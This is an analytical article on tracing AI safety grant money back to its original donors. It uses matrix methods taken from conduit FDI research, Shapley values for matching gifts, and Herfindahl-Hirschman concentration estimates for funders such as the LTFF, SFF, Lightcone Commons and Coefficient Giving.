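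The calculation fails if some group of funds has no recorded source of money outside the group. The money must have come from somewhere, so a failure means that a record is missing. Adding a column for "unknown" to *R* fixes the problem, as long as every row of *R* and *Q* together adds up to 1.

The matrix also treats a year's money as if everybody received it before anybody paid it out. If the pooled fund paid the regranting program in January and received a grant from it in December, the January payment could not have included any of that grant. The error matters only when the payments around a loop are large, in which case the compiler should use periods shorter than a year.

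### Ultimate investors and conduit countries

Economists face the same problem with foreign direct investment (FDI), in which a company in one country owns or controls a business in another. Companies often route these investments through a third country for tax or financial reasons, and standard statistics then list the third country as the investor. *Looking through conduit FDI in search of ultimate investors* (Casella, 2019) uses the matrix inverse above to estimate where the money originally came from.

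The method starts at the country that received the investment and works backward. At each step it takes the recorded shares of the countries that invested directly and estimates how much of each country's investment only passed through it. It traces that part back another step and attributes the rest to that country. This is an absorbing Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random until it reaches one it cannot leave. Casella uses the probabilities only as shares, so the investments themselves don't have to be random.

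Tracing foreign investment to its ultimate investors changes countries' shares substantially. Germany is one of the few countries that publish figures by both direct and ultimate investor. Luxembourg and the Netherlands together made up 41% of foreign investment in Germany by direct investor but 14% by ultimate investor, while the US share rose from 8% to 21%. For China, which does not publish figures by ultimate investor, Casella's method reduced Hong Kong's share from 48% to 12% and raised the US share from 3% to 12%.

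Casella tested the method on twelve countries with published figures for ultimate investors. In all twelve, the estimates were closer to those figures than the ordinary statistics were, and in eight they reduced the discrepancy by more than 40%. The method can't be tested this way on AI safety funds, because hardly any publish a full list of their original donors.

Casella's method allows every country to be partly a conduit and partly an original investor, which is useful for grants because a grantmaker can also be both. The Future of Life Institute, for example, makes grants from an old unconditional gift and from new donations. In a table of future risk, a compiler can enter the old gift under the institute in *R* and trace only the new donations.

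The method gives each country a single conduit share, whichever country its investment goes to. Casella found that this worked badly for Irish investment in the United States. Ireland is mostly a conduit, but according to published figures it is a fairly large ultimate investor in the United States, probably because some American companies had moved their legal headquarters there. The method wrongly traced that money further back. Casella suggests estimating a separate conduit share for each pair of countries.

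The method is also "memoryless", meaning that it assigns the same mix of original investors to all money leaving a country, wherever that money goes next. Casella links this to poor estimates of round-tripping, in which investment leaves a country and comes back through another. In grant data, the same assumption causes errors with earmarks. Suppose A gives a fund $1m to pass to a regranting program, and B gives the fund $1m for its own grants to projects. The ordinary matrix would attribute half of the program's money to B, who supplied none of it. Giving the fund two rows, one for the earmarked money and one for the rest, fixes this.

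The calculation can also trace money forward from a donor. Accoto, Astuti and Catalano (2023), in *A probabilistic method for reconstructing the foreign direct investments network*, looked for the countries where investments ended up. A donor who gives mainly through funds could use the same approach to estimate which projects the money reached.

### The first Lightcone Commons round

Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, the post that launched the platform, published a tentative list of funders for its first round. Few other rounds in the field have mixed individuals, anonymous donors and funds in this way. The amounts are approximate, and funders could still withdraw. Taken at face value, they add up to $24.3m:

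| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others gave $10m | $10.0m | 41.2% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $5.0m | 20.6% |
| An anonymous donor | $3.0m | 12.3% |
| Another anonymous donor | $2.0m | 8.2% |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $2.0m | 8.2% |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | $2.0m | 8.2% |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | $0.2m | 0.8% |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | $0.1m | 0.4% |

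These shares are right for the round as a whole but not for each grant, because the round isn't a true pool. Funders keep control of their money and can choose different projects or rely on different evaluators. They split the cost of a project in proportion to their total budgets only when several of them want to fund it.

Suppose Tallinn and Moskovitz, with budgets of $10m and $5m, are the only funders of a project. Both want it to have $100,000, and Moskovitz alone wants it to have another $50,000. Tallinn pays two thirds of the first $100,000, or $66,667. Moskovitz pays the other $33,333 and all of the extra $50,000, for a total of $83,333. That is 56% of the grant, while the proportional rule would credit him with 33%. If Lightcone Commons publishes who paid for each grant, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does, a compiler should use those figures and apply the proportional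 rule only to funds further back in the chain. Manifund's *Trace* still listed Lightcone Commons as a "planned" source at the end of August 2026.

With Lightcone's "direct grants", a funder gives someone a budget for immediate grants, and the next round may repay that budget. If the grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the round allocates to the project goes back to the grantor's budget. The round's funders have then paid for the grant, and a compiler who records both the direct grant and the round's allocation will count the $10,000 twice.

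Two of the eight entries are funds, so the table doesn't yet give the original donors. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that in 2022 about 40% of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, about 50% from direct donations, and the rest from other institutions. If all of Open Philanthropy's part came from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and if the 2022 shares still held, the round divides like this:

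| Original donor | Share of the round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 41.2% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, directly | 20.6% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through the LTFF | 3.3% |
| Two anonymous donors | 20.6% |
| Donors behind the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, unknown | 8.2% |
| Individual donors to the LTFF | 4.1% |
| Telleen-Lawton and Stuhlmüller | 1.2% |
| Other institutions behind the LTFF | 0.8% |

Tracing the LTFF's money to its donors raises the couple's share from 20.6% to 23.9%. Tallinn's share could rise too, because the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund have both received his money through SFF. If he supplied all the money the LTFF received from other institutions, his share would be 42.0%, before counting any of his money that passed through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

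### How the LTFF's share changes with the year and the rule

The estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's money is the best single figure available, but it is four years old and may depend on how someone dated a grant. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* records $7.783m that Open Philanthropy recommended in February 2022 to cover two years of regranting by the LTFF and its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund, but does not give the split between them. In comments on *EA Funds organisational update*, a 2023 post, the head of EA Funds put the LTFF's 2022 grants at about $10m. If the LTFF got half of the $7.783m and counted it all in 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied 39% of that $10m, close to the published 40%. If the LTFF counted only one year's worth, the share is 19%. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check whether a published share refers to commitments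 or payments.

Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's funding in 2023 is also uncertain. McAleese puts the LTFF's total grants that year at $6.67m. If the fund's income was about the same, Open Philanthropy's $3.1m was 46% of it. But Good Ventures lists two grants to EA Funds totaling $3.15m, of which $150,000 was for operating costs and $3m was for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund together. If these grants are the same money as the $3.1m, and the LTFF got half of the $3m, Open Philanthropy's share falls to 22%.

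Open Philanthropy reports that it later recommended another $5.03m for the two funds and their operating costs, which brings the total with the two amounts above to $15.96m. If half of that went to the LTFF, Open Philanthropy supplied about 20% of the roughly $39m that the fund had granted or still held when it closed. This is consistent with the statement in *EA Funds organisational update* that most of the LTFF's money came from other sources. In late 2023, however, Open Philanthropy matched donations at two to one, so it supplied two thirds of that part of the LTFF's income.

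| Basis for the LTFF's shares | Open Philanthropy's share | Its part of the LTFF's $2m | Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 40% | $0.80m | 23.9% |
| 2022, half of one year's installment | 19% | $0.39m | 22.2% |
| 2023, using $3.1m | 46% | $0.93m | 24.4% |
| 2023, using half of $3m | 22% | $0.45m | 22.4% |
| 2022 and 2023 together, using 40% and $3.1m | 43% | $0.85m | 24.1% |
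| Lifetime, half of the listed grants | 20% | $0.40m | 22.2% |
| Matched donations only | 67% | $1.33m | 26.1% |
| Oldest money first | Unpublished | $0 to $2m | 20.6% to 28.8% |

The estimates of Open Philanthropy's part range from $0.39m to $1.33m, but the couple's share of the round changes by only about four percentage points because the LTFF supplied just 8% of the money. A compiler who cares mainly about the round could use any of these years without changing the order of the largest donors. The choice of year matters much more in an account of the LTFF itself, where Open Philanthropy's share could be anywhere from 20% to 67%.

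Accounting for earmarks before dividing the pool makes little difference here. EA Funds described Open Philanthropy's grants as having had minimal restrictions, so most of the money mixed with other donations. The main exception is operating money. Open Philanthropy had recently covered EA Funds' entire operations budget, about $700,000 a year for its four funds, and a compiler should exclude that money when dividing the grants among donors.

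The oldest-money-first rule is the hardest to apply, because it needs information EA Funds has not published. Under this rule, the balance the LTFF held when it closed in August 2026 was the last money to arrive. Manifund reports that the fund gave away around $5–6m a year through 2024, far more than its final balance of about $3.7m, so little of the 2022 money would be left. EA Funds' *Institutional Funding* names Open Philanthropy as the largest institutional donor but gives no percentages for the later years.

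Dividing grants in proportion to all the money in the fund also makes old shares less relevant. If the LTFF spent half of its available money in 2023, half in 2024 and a quarter in 2025, only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 19%, of the money it held at the end of 2022 would have remained at the end of 2025. The real rates may have been different, but most of the money behind the 2022 figure had been spent by the time Lightcone Commons opened. Using the figure is still reasonable if the table is labeled "2022 shares" and includes the range.

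### Where the rest of the LTFF's money went

According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's managers decided to close the fund instead of handing its name to a new team because they were stepping back and believed that donors had trusted them in particular. Apart from the money for Lightcone Commons and existing applicants, about $0.9m went to the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since one of the LTFF's managers had founded the platform.

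A change of managers doesn't change the original donors. If the Transformative AI Fund makes its first grants entirely from the LTFF's $0.9m, those grants have the same original donors as the LTFF's last grants, and Open Philanthropy's share is 40% on the 2022 figures. If the new fund first raises another $2.7m from other donors, the LTFF's money is a quarter of the total and Open Philanthropy's share falls to 10%. The new fund's row in the matrix will therefore need frequent updates in its first year, but the LTFF's row can stay as it was when the fund closed.

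### The round after it grew

By November 1, 2026, Lightcone Commons expected the first round to grant about $45m, nearly twice the total on the launch list. Manifund notes that the platform's site still lists about $2m each for the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, but no longer gives amounts for other donors or includes the anonymous ones. Each fund's share has therefore fallen from 8.2% to 4.4%.

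Multiplying everyone else's launch amounts by the same factor would be wrong, because the growth may have come from one person. If Tallinn's contribution stayed at $10m, his share fell from 41% to 22%, but he may have given more. About $20.7m, or 46% of the round, has no published source. Choosing between the lowest and highest estimates for the LTFF changes the attribution of only $0.94m, about 2% of the larger round, so knowing the funders' final amounts would improve the attribution far more than a better rule for the LTFF.

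## Matching gifts, replaced money, and who caused a grant

Tracing payments shows whose money paid for a grant, but not who caused the grant. A gift can bring in matching money from another donor. It can also replace money that another donor would have given to the same project, which leaves that donor free to spend their own money elsewhere.

Finding out what a gift caused requires estimating what would have happened without it. A compiler who only wants the field's total or a list of its donors can skip this step. The estimate matters to a donor choosing between funds and to anyone judging whether a fundraiser or matching offer worked. It also matters when a source mixes the two kinds of credit, for example by counting an organization's own gifts together with gifts it persuaded others to make.

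### The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 match

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) with a matching offer. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that other people gave, up to $3.5m. It made the same offer to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

When Open Philanthropy added $2 to a $1 donation to the LTFF, the donor paid for a third of the resulting $3 but caused the fund to receive all of it, provided that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have withheld its $2. The $2 was probably not new money for the field, though, because Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* that it would probably have gone to the organization's other grants for the long-term future.

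The earlier fixed grants could have the opposite effect. Linch (2023), one of the LTFF's managers, wrote that an extra $1 from the public could previously have led Open Philanthropy to cut its grant by $1 and spend it on other projects. The donor's own payment is $1 in every row of this table:

| Arrangement | Change for the LTFF | Change for Open Philanthropy's other projects | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
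| Fixed grant, which Open Philanthropy cuts by $1 | $0 | +$1 | +$1 |
| Fixed grant, which Open Philanthropy leaves alone | +$1 | $0 | +$1 |
| Match that would otherwise go partly unclaimed | +$3 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Match that other donors would claim in full anyway | +$1 | $0 | +$1 |

The last row probably describes most of the LTFF's donors. According to an update under the announcement by calebp, the head of EA Funds, donors had claimed the whole $3.5m by December 21, 2023, more than a month before the deadline. Claiming it took $1.75m of gifts. If one person who gave $1,000 had not given, later donors would probably have claimed the same $2,000. At the EA Infrastructure Fund, donors had claimed only $1.3m of the $3.5m, so an extra $1 there probably did bring in $2.

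The stated aim of the matching offer was to make the two funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them. Some fund managers had been giving that opinion more weight than either calebp or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. The offer excluded money from anyone who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5m a year, or who seemed to give more than $20m a year to related causes. Zabel thought matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on the existing large funders.

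In terms of payments, the match seems to have worked against this aim, because Open Philanthropy supplied two thirds of the matched money, compared with a published 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. But its contribution now depended on whether other people thought the fund was worth supporting. Someone compiling grant data can record this by marking the $3.5m as conditional.

### Conditional gifts and matching pledges

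Jaan Tallinn offered $10m to the first round of *Lightcone Commons* on condition that other funders gave $10m. The others on the launch list offered a total of $14.3m. Suppose Tallinn would have paid nothing if they had fallen short. Without the anonymous donor who offered $3m, the others would still have offered $11.3m, enough to meet the condition. Without Dustin Moskovitz's $5m, they would have offered only $9.3m, and the round would also have lost Tallinn's $10m. Moskovitz's decision would therefore have made a difference of $15m to the round, three times what he offered.

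This result depends on the exact size of the two anonymous offers, which Manifund gives only as "$3m+" and "$2m+", so the real amounts may have been higher. If either donor had offered another $0.7m, the condition would have been met without Moskovitz, and the difference he made would have fallen from $15m to $5m. His share of the payments would have fallen only from 20.6% to 20.0%.

If Tallinn still gave $10m after the round grew to about $45m, only a funder who gave more than $25m of the remaining $35m or so could have determined whether he made his gift.

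Tallinn has made a similar offer for a prize that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is organizing to encourage inspections between AI companies. He will give at least $5m, plus up to $5m more to match other gifts at a rate of 1:2. If this means $1 from him for every $2 from others, other donors must give $10m to claim the full match. The prize would then total $20m, the top of the advertised range. Other donors would have caused $15m of that, made up of their own $10m and the $5m match it triggered.

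SFF introduced matching pledges for its grantees in 2025. It recommended $34.33m that year, of which $9.71m (28%) was conditional on outside donations. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants choose their own matching rate. At a rate of 0.25, outside donors pay 80% of the combined money, and at a rate of 4 they pay 20%.

Applicants who ask for a pledge get extra weight in SFF's recommendations, because its software counts some of the outside money as a benefit of the pledge. Grantees can also tell donors that their gifts will bring in money from SFF. Both claims can be true, but adding the amounts together counts the same dollars twice.

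A matched gift isn't good evidence that the pledge attracted it, because a gift qualifies even if the donor had planned it before the pledge or never heard of the pledge. A gift doesn't qualify if it comes, directly or indirectly, from a funder of the round, so SFF also has to trace gifts to their original donors. In 2024, when Tallinn was the only funder, SFF's rule would have excluded money from any entity he funded. A strict reading would include the LTFF, which had received his money through SFF.

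One of the largest pledges in 2025 was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which SFF recommended for $1,607,000 in total. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1,802,437 in December 2025 and that MIRI secured the full match. At a one-to-one rate, donors gave about $195,000 more than the match required. If all the gifts qualified, MIRI could have lost any single gift smaller than $195,000 and still claimed the full match.

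MIRI's first count, in January, was just over $1.6m. On that count, a $50,000 donor could also have been responsible for nearly $50,000 of SFF's money. The later count added late-arriving checks and employer matches, which reduced the donor's causal credit to the $50,000 they had given.

### When one donor's money replaces another's

Grantmakers call it "funging", from "fungible", when a gift leads another donor to give less to the same recipient. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do 2022), a report for Founders Pledge, gives the example of a charity that can use $100 and a large donor who will cover any shortfall. If someone else gives $50, the charity still gets $100, and the large donor has $50 left for other things. The effect of that person's gift depends entirely on how the large donor uses the remaining $50.

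Suppose a large funder plans to pay the full $1m cost of a project, and a new donor then gives the project $400,000. The project could use more than $1m.

| The large funder's response | Extra money for the project | Extra money for the large funder's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts its grant by $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Cuts its grant by $240,000 | $160,000 | $240,000 |
| Does not cut its grant | $400,000 | $0 |

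In the top row, the new donor paid for 40% of the project, but the gift in effect funded the large funder's next choice. If that choice does 80% as much good per dollar, the gift did as much good as $320,000 of extra money for the original project. If the next choice is in global health, AI safety gets no extra money, even though its records show a new donor.

Real funders seldom respond so mechanically. Flynn-Do points out that some funders are reluctant to pay an organization's whole budget, so a gift from someone else can lead them to give more. Others know too little about an organization's funding to respond at all.

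A large funder can try to keep small donations from replacing its own money by promising a fixed share of whatever a project still needs, but this may only delay the replacement. Suppose a project has a one-off cost, and each year the funder pays half of what remains. An extra $1 from a small donor reduces the funder's payment by 50 cents the next year, 25 cents the year after, and so on, until the reductions add up to the full $1.

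A funder's policy can also change. According to a note later added to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), since 2016 Good Ventures has given to GiveWell's top charities from a budget that does not depend on how much the charities still need. A small donor's effect on Good Ventures' grants could therefore differ between 2015 and 2016, even for the same gift to the same charity.

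Asking donors what they would have done may not help, because they have a reason to hide it. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to pay everything a charity needs. Each would rather support something else and let the other pay, so neither has an incentive to be honest about their plans.

MIRI's fundraiser may also have involved replacement. Its goal was $6m, and in January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9m to complete it. If this donor would have covered a shortfall of any size, the December gifts and SFF's match only reduced what the donor had to give, and the December donors caused MIRI to receive nothing extra. If the donor would have given $2.9m regardless, the December donors together may have caused MIRI to receive as much as $3.4m more. MIRI has not reported which is closer to the truth.

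### The Shapley value

Causal credit often fails to add up to the amount given. In the LTFF match, the fund would have received $3 less without the donor and $2 less without Open Philanthropy. That makes $5 of credit for $3 of money. The Shapley value, from the branch of mathematics that studies cooperation, divides credit so that the parts always add up to the total. It takes every order in which the parties could have joined, measures how much each party adds on joining, and averages the results. For *n* parties:

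Shapley value of a party = (sum of what the party adds in each order) ÷ *n*!

Here *n*! is the number of possible orders. Two parties can join in only two:

| Order | The donor adds | Open Philanthropy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Donor first | $1 | $2 |
| Open Philanthropy first | $3 | $0 |
| Average | $2 | $1 |

When Open Philanthropy joins first, it adds nothing because there is no gift to match. The donor gets two thirds of the credit, although they paid only one third of the money.

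This calculation ignores what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with its $2. If the money would have done half as much good elsewhere, Open Philanthropy adds $1 when it joins first, and each party's Shapley value is $1.50. If the money would have done just as much good elsewhere, the donor's value is $1 and Open Philanthropy's is $2, which is what each paid. So payments are a reasonable guide to causal credit when a matching funder has other uses for the money that are nearly as good.

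Nuño Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that donors should use this measure instead of simple causal credit. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. The joint project needs them both, so each would get causal credit for all 15 units. A donor who wants the most causal credit would therefore choose the joint project, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who use it would choose the separate projects.

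Sempere also shows that causal credit can add up to less than the amount given. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation pays $1m for bed nets, and the British government would otherwise have paid $500,000 and has no other use for the money. The foundation made a difference of $500,000 and the government made none, so half of the $1m is credited to no one. Shapley values credit the foundation with $750,000 and the government with $250,000.

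The same method works for the Lightcone Commons launch list if Tallinn's offer is all or nothing and we ignore other uses of the money. The eight funders can join in 40,320 orders, but the calculation is manageable because each funder other than Tallinn gets credit for their own contribution, which leaves only Tallinn's $10m to divide. That money arrives once Tallinn, Moskovitz and enough of the others have joined.

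| Funder | Paid | Loss to the round without that funder | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $10.0m | $10.0m | $3.5m |
| Moskovitz | $5.0m | $15.0m | $8.5m |
| Anonymous donor of $3m | $3.0m | $3.0m | $4.5m |
| Three funders of $2m, together | $6.0m | $6.0m, counting each separately | $7.5m |
| Two smallest donors, together | $0.3m | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Total | $24.3m | $34.3m | $24.3m |

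Tallinn paid the most but gets less credit than Moskovitz because Tallinn made his contribution conditional on what other people did. If he had given $10m unconditionally, he would have received credit for all of it.

The Shapley value can mislead someone who is deciding where to give. Suppose Alice has already paid her $1,000 toward the joint project. Bob can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. A simple Shapley calculation still credits him with only 7.5 for completing it, so if he relies on it he will choose the option that adds 10. Treating Alice's payment as fixed solves the problem, because Bob then gets credit for all 15. Deciding what to treat as fixed is harder when funders give every year and adjust to one another's decisions.

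The result also depends on how the parties are grouped. In Sempere's example, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if ten government agencies count separately. This is a serious problem when money passes through intermediaries. In the LTFF match, suppose Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy count as separate parties and the $2 depends on both of them. The three parties then share the credit for the $2 equally, and the credit on Open Philanthropy's side rises from $1 to $1.33. Adding another intermediary whose agreement was necessary would raise it further, even though nobody had given more money.

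The calculation also requires knowing what every possible group of funders would have given. Eight funders can form 256 groups, counting the empty one, and only one of those groups took part. The calculation was unusually easy for the launch list because Tallinn had stated his condition publicly.

### How to record payments and causes

Giving What We Can's impact evaluations show how uncertain causal estimates can be even when an organization works hard on them. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimates that an average person who pledges 10% of their income gives about $100,000 before retirement. Giving What We Can credits itself and its partners with about $15,000 of that, after discounting for later gifts, less effective charities and donations that people would have made anyway. More cautious assumptions reduce this to $6,000. The previous evaluation's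 figure was $24,000, and Whitfield attributes most of the fall to changes in method and data rather than in what pledges are worth.

A measure of concentration should therefore use payments. Two people with the same records should get the same answer, and a grantee's accounts can confirm it. Causal credit belongs in a separate column, labeled with the method and the assumption about what would otherwise have happened. For the money that passed through the LTFF match, the entries would be:

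| Measure | Other donors | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | $1.75m | $3.50m |
| Caused, if Open Philanthropy would have given the LTFF nothing without the gifts | $5.25m | $3.50m |
| Caused, if Open Philanthropy would have given the LTFF $3.5m anyway | $1.75m | $3.50m |
| Shapley value, treating the other donors as one party and ignoring other uses of the money | $3.50m | $1.75m |

Only the top row belongs in a calculation of donors' shares. The compiler should also mark which payments depended on someone else's gift, because the payments alone understate some risks. If none of MIRI's December donors had given, MIRI would have lost both their $1.8m and SFF's $1.6m.

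## How attribution changes measured concentration

Payments are the right basis for measuring concentration, but the result still depends on whether each payment is credited to the intermediary or the original donor. Crediting original donors can make a field look more concentrated if several apparent funders are spending one person's money, or less concentrated if one apparent funder is spending money from hundreds of people.

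Attribution usually joins some rows and splits others. Joining two rows with shares *x* and *y* raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared shares, by 2*xy*, because (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + *y*² + 2*xy*. Splitting a row into shares *x* and *y* lowers the index by the same amount.

### When the index rises

Suppose a fund has share *m* of the field. One donor provides a fraction *a* of its money, and many small donors provide the rest. The first donor's direct gifts are a share *D* of the field. The field's total stays fixed, so the compiler has to remove double counting first.

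- Before attribution, the donor and the fund contribute *D*² + *m*² to the index.
- After attribution, the donor contributes (*D* + *am*)², and the small donors' squared shares are close to zero.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the change:

change in HHI = 2*aDm* + *a*²*m*² − *m*² = *m*[2*aD* − (1 − *a*²)*m*]

The term 2*aD* is the effect of adding the donor's part of the fund to what the donor already gives. It is large when the donor is large, even if the fund is tiny. The term (1 − *a*²)*m* is the effect of splitting the fund's row among its donors. If all the money came from one donor, *a* would be 1 and this term would be zero. If the donor supplied 40%, *a*² would be 0.16, so 84% of the fund's squared share would disappear. The *m* outside the brackets scales both effects to the size of the fund.

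Attributing a fund's grants to its original donors can raise or lower measured concentration, depending on how much those donors also give directly. Suppose a fund provides 10% of the field's funding and gets 40% of its money from one large donor and the rest from many donors too small to affect the result. If the large donor directly gives another 50% of the field's funding, attribution raises its share to 54% and removes the fund's 10% share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared funding shares, then changes by 0.54² − 0.50² − 0.10², or about +0.032. If the same donor directly gave only 5%, the change would be 0.09² − 0.05² − 0.10², or about −0.004.

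The index rises when 2*aD* is greater than (1 − *a*²)*m*. Solving for *a* shows how much of the fund the donor must supply:

*a* > √(*r*² + 1) − *r*, where *r* = *D* ÷ *m*

| Donor's direct giving, compared with the fund | Part of the fund the donor must supply for the index to rise |
|---|---|
| None | The index cannot rise |
| Half as large | More than 62% |
| Equal | More than 41% |
| Twice as large | More than 24% |
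| 5 times | More than 10% |
| 10 times | More than 5% |
| 100 times | More than 0.5% |

The common claim that attributing grants to their original donors raises measured concentration is nearly always true for a small fund with a dominant donor behind it, but false for a large fund whose donors give little elsewhere.

If a fund has several large donors, the compiler adds up their terms:

change in HHI = *m*[2(*a*₁*D*₁ + *a*₂*D*₂ + …) − (1 − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − …)*m*]

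### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023

For 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $46m for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $30m for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $4.3m for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). To avoid double counting, McAleese subtracted the $3.1m that Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's row. Moving it back changes the shares:

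| | LTFF as its own donor | Open Philanthropy's money moved back |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46.0m (57%) | $49.1m (61%) |
| SFF | $30.0m (37%) | $30.0m (37%) |
| LTFF, or its other donors | $4.3m (5%) | $1.2m (1%), from many donors |
| HHI | 0.471 | 0.513 |

Here *D* is 0.573, *m* is 0.054 and *a* is 0.72, and the formula gives the same increase of 0.043. This assumes that the $46m is what remained after McAleese's subtraction. If it still included the $3.1m, the increase would be almost identical.

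The true value of *a* is uncertain because the $3.1m may have covered work outside AI safety or another fund. Using the two earlier estimates of Open Philanthropy's 2023 share, the index rises by 0.026 at 46% and by 0.011 at 22%. Open Philanthropy's direct giving was almost eleven times the LTFF's, so any value of *a* above about 5% would raise the index. Both estimates are well above that, so attribution almost certainly raises the index, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

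McAleese's decision to include Lightspeed Grants in the row for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mattered more. SFF says its announcement for late 2023 included $9.62m of Lightspeed's grants at Jaan Tallinn's request. If all of that money counts as AI safety, giving Lightspeed its own row would have lowered the index before attribution from 0.471 to 0.410. Attributing both rows to Tallinn would then raise the index by 0.061, which is twice the product of their shares (2 × 25.4% × 12.0%). Nothing would offset that increase, because all the money in both rows came from Tallinn.

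### SFF's 2026 Main Round

Attribution made no difference to the index for SFF's previous round, because replacing "SFF" with "Jaan Tallinn" leaves the amount in the row unchanged. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), twelve recommenders worked for Tallinn alone, and SFF expected to distribute $34.92m.

The 2026 Main Round is more complicated because Dustin Moskovitz joined as a funder. Of the $63.13m that SFF recommended, Tallinn funds $34.10m (54%) and Moskovitz funds $29.03m (46%). Within the round, attribution replaces one apparent funder with two almost equal ones, so the index falls from 1 to 0.50.

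Across the whole field, the same change raises the index. Manifund puts SFF's expected giving for 2026 at $64m, in a table whose 2026 column adds up to $1.852 billion. Dividing the $64m in the round's proportions gives $34.6m from Tallinn and $29.4m from Moskovitz. If the whole of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion row belongs to Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, there are two effects:

- Splitting SFF's row lowers the index by 2 × 34.6 × 29.4 ÷ 1,852², or 0.0006.
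- Joining Moskovitz's part to Coefficient's row raises it by 2 × 1,000 × 29.4 ÷ 1,852², or 0.0172.

The index rises from 0.330 to 0.346. SFF gained a funder, which sounds like diversification, but the new funder was already the field's largest.

A compiler who relied on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for applications would credit the full $64m to Tallinn and find no change in measured concentration. That page, which is out of date, calls Tallinn "the Funder of this round" and estimates $20m to $40m for all the fund's 2026 rounds together.

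Moskovitz's $29m may also be part of Coefficient's $1 billion. Manifund took the $1 billion figure from Coefficient's plans for catastrophic risks in 2026, and the published amounts don't show whether those plans include his gifts through SFF. SFF names Moskovitz rather than Coefficient as the funder, and *Lightcone Commons* does the same for a similar arrangement. That suggests two separate budgets, but Coefficient could still count both as part of the couple's giving.

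A compiler can search Coefficient's grant lists for grants to the round's recipients that match Moskovitz's amounts exactly. A match would show an overlap, but finding none would prove little because Coefficient's public database omits several of its largest AI safety grants.

Whether the money is in both rows makes little difference to measured concentration. If it is, the total falls by $29.4m, or 1.6%, and Moskovitz and Tuna's amount stays at $1 billion. The index is then 0.340 instead of 0.346, which is still higher than before attribution.

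### Astralis, a fund with many donors

Attributing grants to their original donors is most likely to lower measured concentration in the case of the Astralis Foundation, whose donors live in several countries. Manifund reports that the foundation had mobilized more than $60m by August 2026 and planned to reach about $100m by the end of the year. The planned total would be 5.4% of the 2026 column.

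Suppose Astralis has thirteen donors who each give the same amount and appear nowhere else in the table. Its contribution to the index falls from 0.0029 to 0.0002, and the index for the field falls from 0.330 to 0.327. More donors would barely lower the index further, since splitting the fund among thirteen already removes 92% of its squared share.

But the index can rise even when an intermediary has no dominant donor. Coefficient's row is ten times as large as Astralis's, so the index would rise if Moskovitz and Tuna supplied as little as 5% of Astralis's money. If the couple were one of thirteen equal donors, they would supply 7.7%, and attribution would raise the index by 0.0018 instead of lowering it by 0.0027. There is no sign that they are, but the change in the index depends on who the donors are as much as on how many there are. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and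 their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy, but that policy alone would not exclude another large philanthropist.

Astralis's row may also overlap with Macroscopic Ventures's. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites proposals for about $10m of grants on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, and names Macroscopic Ventures as the foundation's partner. If both funders include the full $10m in their annual figures, the column counts it twice, and the repeated amount would be 0.5% of the total.

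### The whole field

The next table lists the amounts from Manifund's funder table, with a rule for crediting each row. Many of the amounts are Manifund's estimates, and the 2026 column includes money that funders had not yet given.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Credit after attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | The Foundation |
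| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Many clients |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Macroscopic |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | Many donors |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Tallinn in 2025; Tallinn 54%, Moskovitz and Tuna 46% in 2026 |
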